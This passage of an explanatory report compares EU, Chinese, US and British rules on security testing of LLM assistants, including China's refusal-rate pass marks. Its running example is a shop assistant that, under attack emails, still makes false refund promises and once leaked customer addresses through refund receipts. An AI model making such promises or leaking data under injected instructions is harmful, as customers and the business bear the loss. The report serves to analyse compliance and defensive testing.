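False promises are harder to classify. After its fix, the assistant still makes a false promise in response to 6 of 1,000 attack emails, and a customer could use that promise to demand a late return. The requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the compliance firm IBF Solutions reports that, in the Commission's view, products don't have to be entirely free of vulnerabilities. The shop could therefore argue that the remaining loss is small and that it has done what it reasonably can. No authority has had to decide such a case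 yet because the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027.

The Act makes it difficult for a manufacturer to comply by learning as little as possible about its product's flaws, because avoiding them would breach its separate duties to assess risks and to test. The manufacturer could still choose weak tests, because the law doesn't specify how many attacks to send or how skilled the testers must be.

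The provider of a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act can use one set of cybersecurity evidence for both that Act and the AI Act. The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

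### China's assessment and its pass marks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the authorities. An assistant that only discusses orders might fall outside this duty, but the wording is broad enough that a company should check before launching. Applications that call a model already on file can generally follow a simpler registration procedure.

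The standard GB/T 45654-2025 supports this filing and registration. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry for the standard, classes it as recommended. It therefore isn't binding in itself, but a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to get its service approved. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the standard's figures.

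| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Needed to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by automated tools | 90% in each check |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

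The last test prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, disclosing trade secrets, and violating rights over personal information. The provider must update the question banks at least once a month and reassess the service after important model updates.

An overall pass rate can hide a model's complete failure in one category. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks but only 20 for each of the others, including personal information. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 questions on personal information, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 of them. A model that fails all 10 and passes everything else scores 99%, well above the required 90%.

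The standard also requires providers to monitor input for attacks, including injection. Evaluators check this by looking for a detection method and logs in the provider's documents. The standard sets no acceptable success rate for injection attacks, and its question tests measure what the model writes, so a service could pass without anyone trying to hijack its tools. CSET's translator chose "safety" over "security" in most places because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. CSET also finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

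### US federal procurement

The US government used its buying power to make suppliers follow NIST's framework. White House memorandum M-22-18, issued in 2022, required federal agencies to get a signed statement from the producers of software they used. A company official signs a standard form, introduced in 2024, attesting that, among other things, the company checks for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes before each release.

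In January 2026, memorandum M-26-05 withdrew this general requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs according to risk, and it may still ask for the form. A supplier therefore has to check its contract to see whether it must attest. A company selling the same assistant to two agencies might face strict demands from one and hardly any from the other.

The form was never a strong test of an LLM application, because a company could truthfully sign it after scanning its ordinary code for known flaws, without ever sending the model a malicious email. But knowingly making a false statement to the government can lead to prosecution, so the form gives executives a reason to ask their developers what they tested.

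### Voluntary texts that name testing before release

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and it became the basis for ETSI EN 304 223. Both are voluntary and consist of 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. They specify who tests an AI system and when more explicitly than the EU laws do.

The texts require developers to make sure that every model, application and system they release has been security tested. Operators, the organisations that deploy a system, must test it again beforehand with the developer's support. The texts recommend independent testers with skills suited to the AI system, and say that developers should share the test findings with operators. Developers must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

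In the sale to the furniture store, the shop is the developer and the store is at least partly the operator. If their contract refers to EN 304 223, the store has good grounds to request the testers' report. Without such a contract, neither side has to follow the standard. Following it doesn't automatically satisfy Article 15, because EU law presumes compliance only for standards that the EU has listed for that purpose. Neither the standard nor Article 15 sets a number of attacks or a pass mark, so the two companies would still have to agree on those.

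### Fixed numbers or measures suited to the risk

Under China's approach, a provider knows in advance what score it needs, an inspector can repeat the test, and a small company can tell without a lawyer whether it passes. But the same 90% threshold applies to a service that writes poems and to one that discusses people's medical records, apart from a general requirement for extra protection in sensitive fields. A provider that writes its own test questions also has an incentive to write easy ones.

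EU law requires more security effort when the possible harm is greater, so an assistant that pays refunds needs more protection than one that gives opening hours. This approach means the law doesn't have to change whenever researchers invent a new attack, but it leaves companies unsure what they must do. Two companies with the same product can reach different conclusions about what is appropriate, and they may learn who was right only after an incident. The EU was relying on technical standards to supply the detail, but the standards were late, which helped to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

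Fixed pass marks suit harmful content better than security, for the same reason that the shop's gate limits the rate of false promises but allows no leaked data at all. The EU's method of starting from each product and its risks works better against attackers, if the company analyses those risks honestly.

### Whether compliance shows security

The version of the assistant that leaked addresses through refund receipts shows that a product can be compliant and still insecure. It could have passed China's question tests, because the leak required a customer account and somebody else's order number. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the shop could have based its risk assessment on a threat model that didn't mention receipts, run its pipeline tests and signed the declaration in good faith. The shop would have assessed itself, so no outsider would have had to check the product. Selling that version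 became a clear breach only once the testers found the leak.

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) goes further and argues that using LLMs to build security infrastructure conflicts with many of the EU's security duties and with good practice. Some of the evidence is out of date, since the claim that models can write only the simplest code relies partly on studies from 2022 and 2023. The proposed remedies are less dated. Ludvigsen recommends surrounding the model with other systems (as the shop does with its refund checks), following security norms that go beyond the legal requirements, and in some situations not using an LLM at all.

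The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties haven't started, so it is too early to say whether it makes products more secure. Manufacturers will have to keep a file of test reports, which should at least make it harder for them to claim tests they never ran. But they only have to show that file to the authorities. The furniture store will see only the CE mark and the declaration of conformity, so it should still ask for the test report before it signs.
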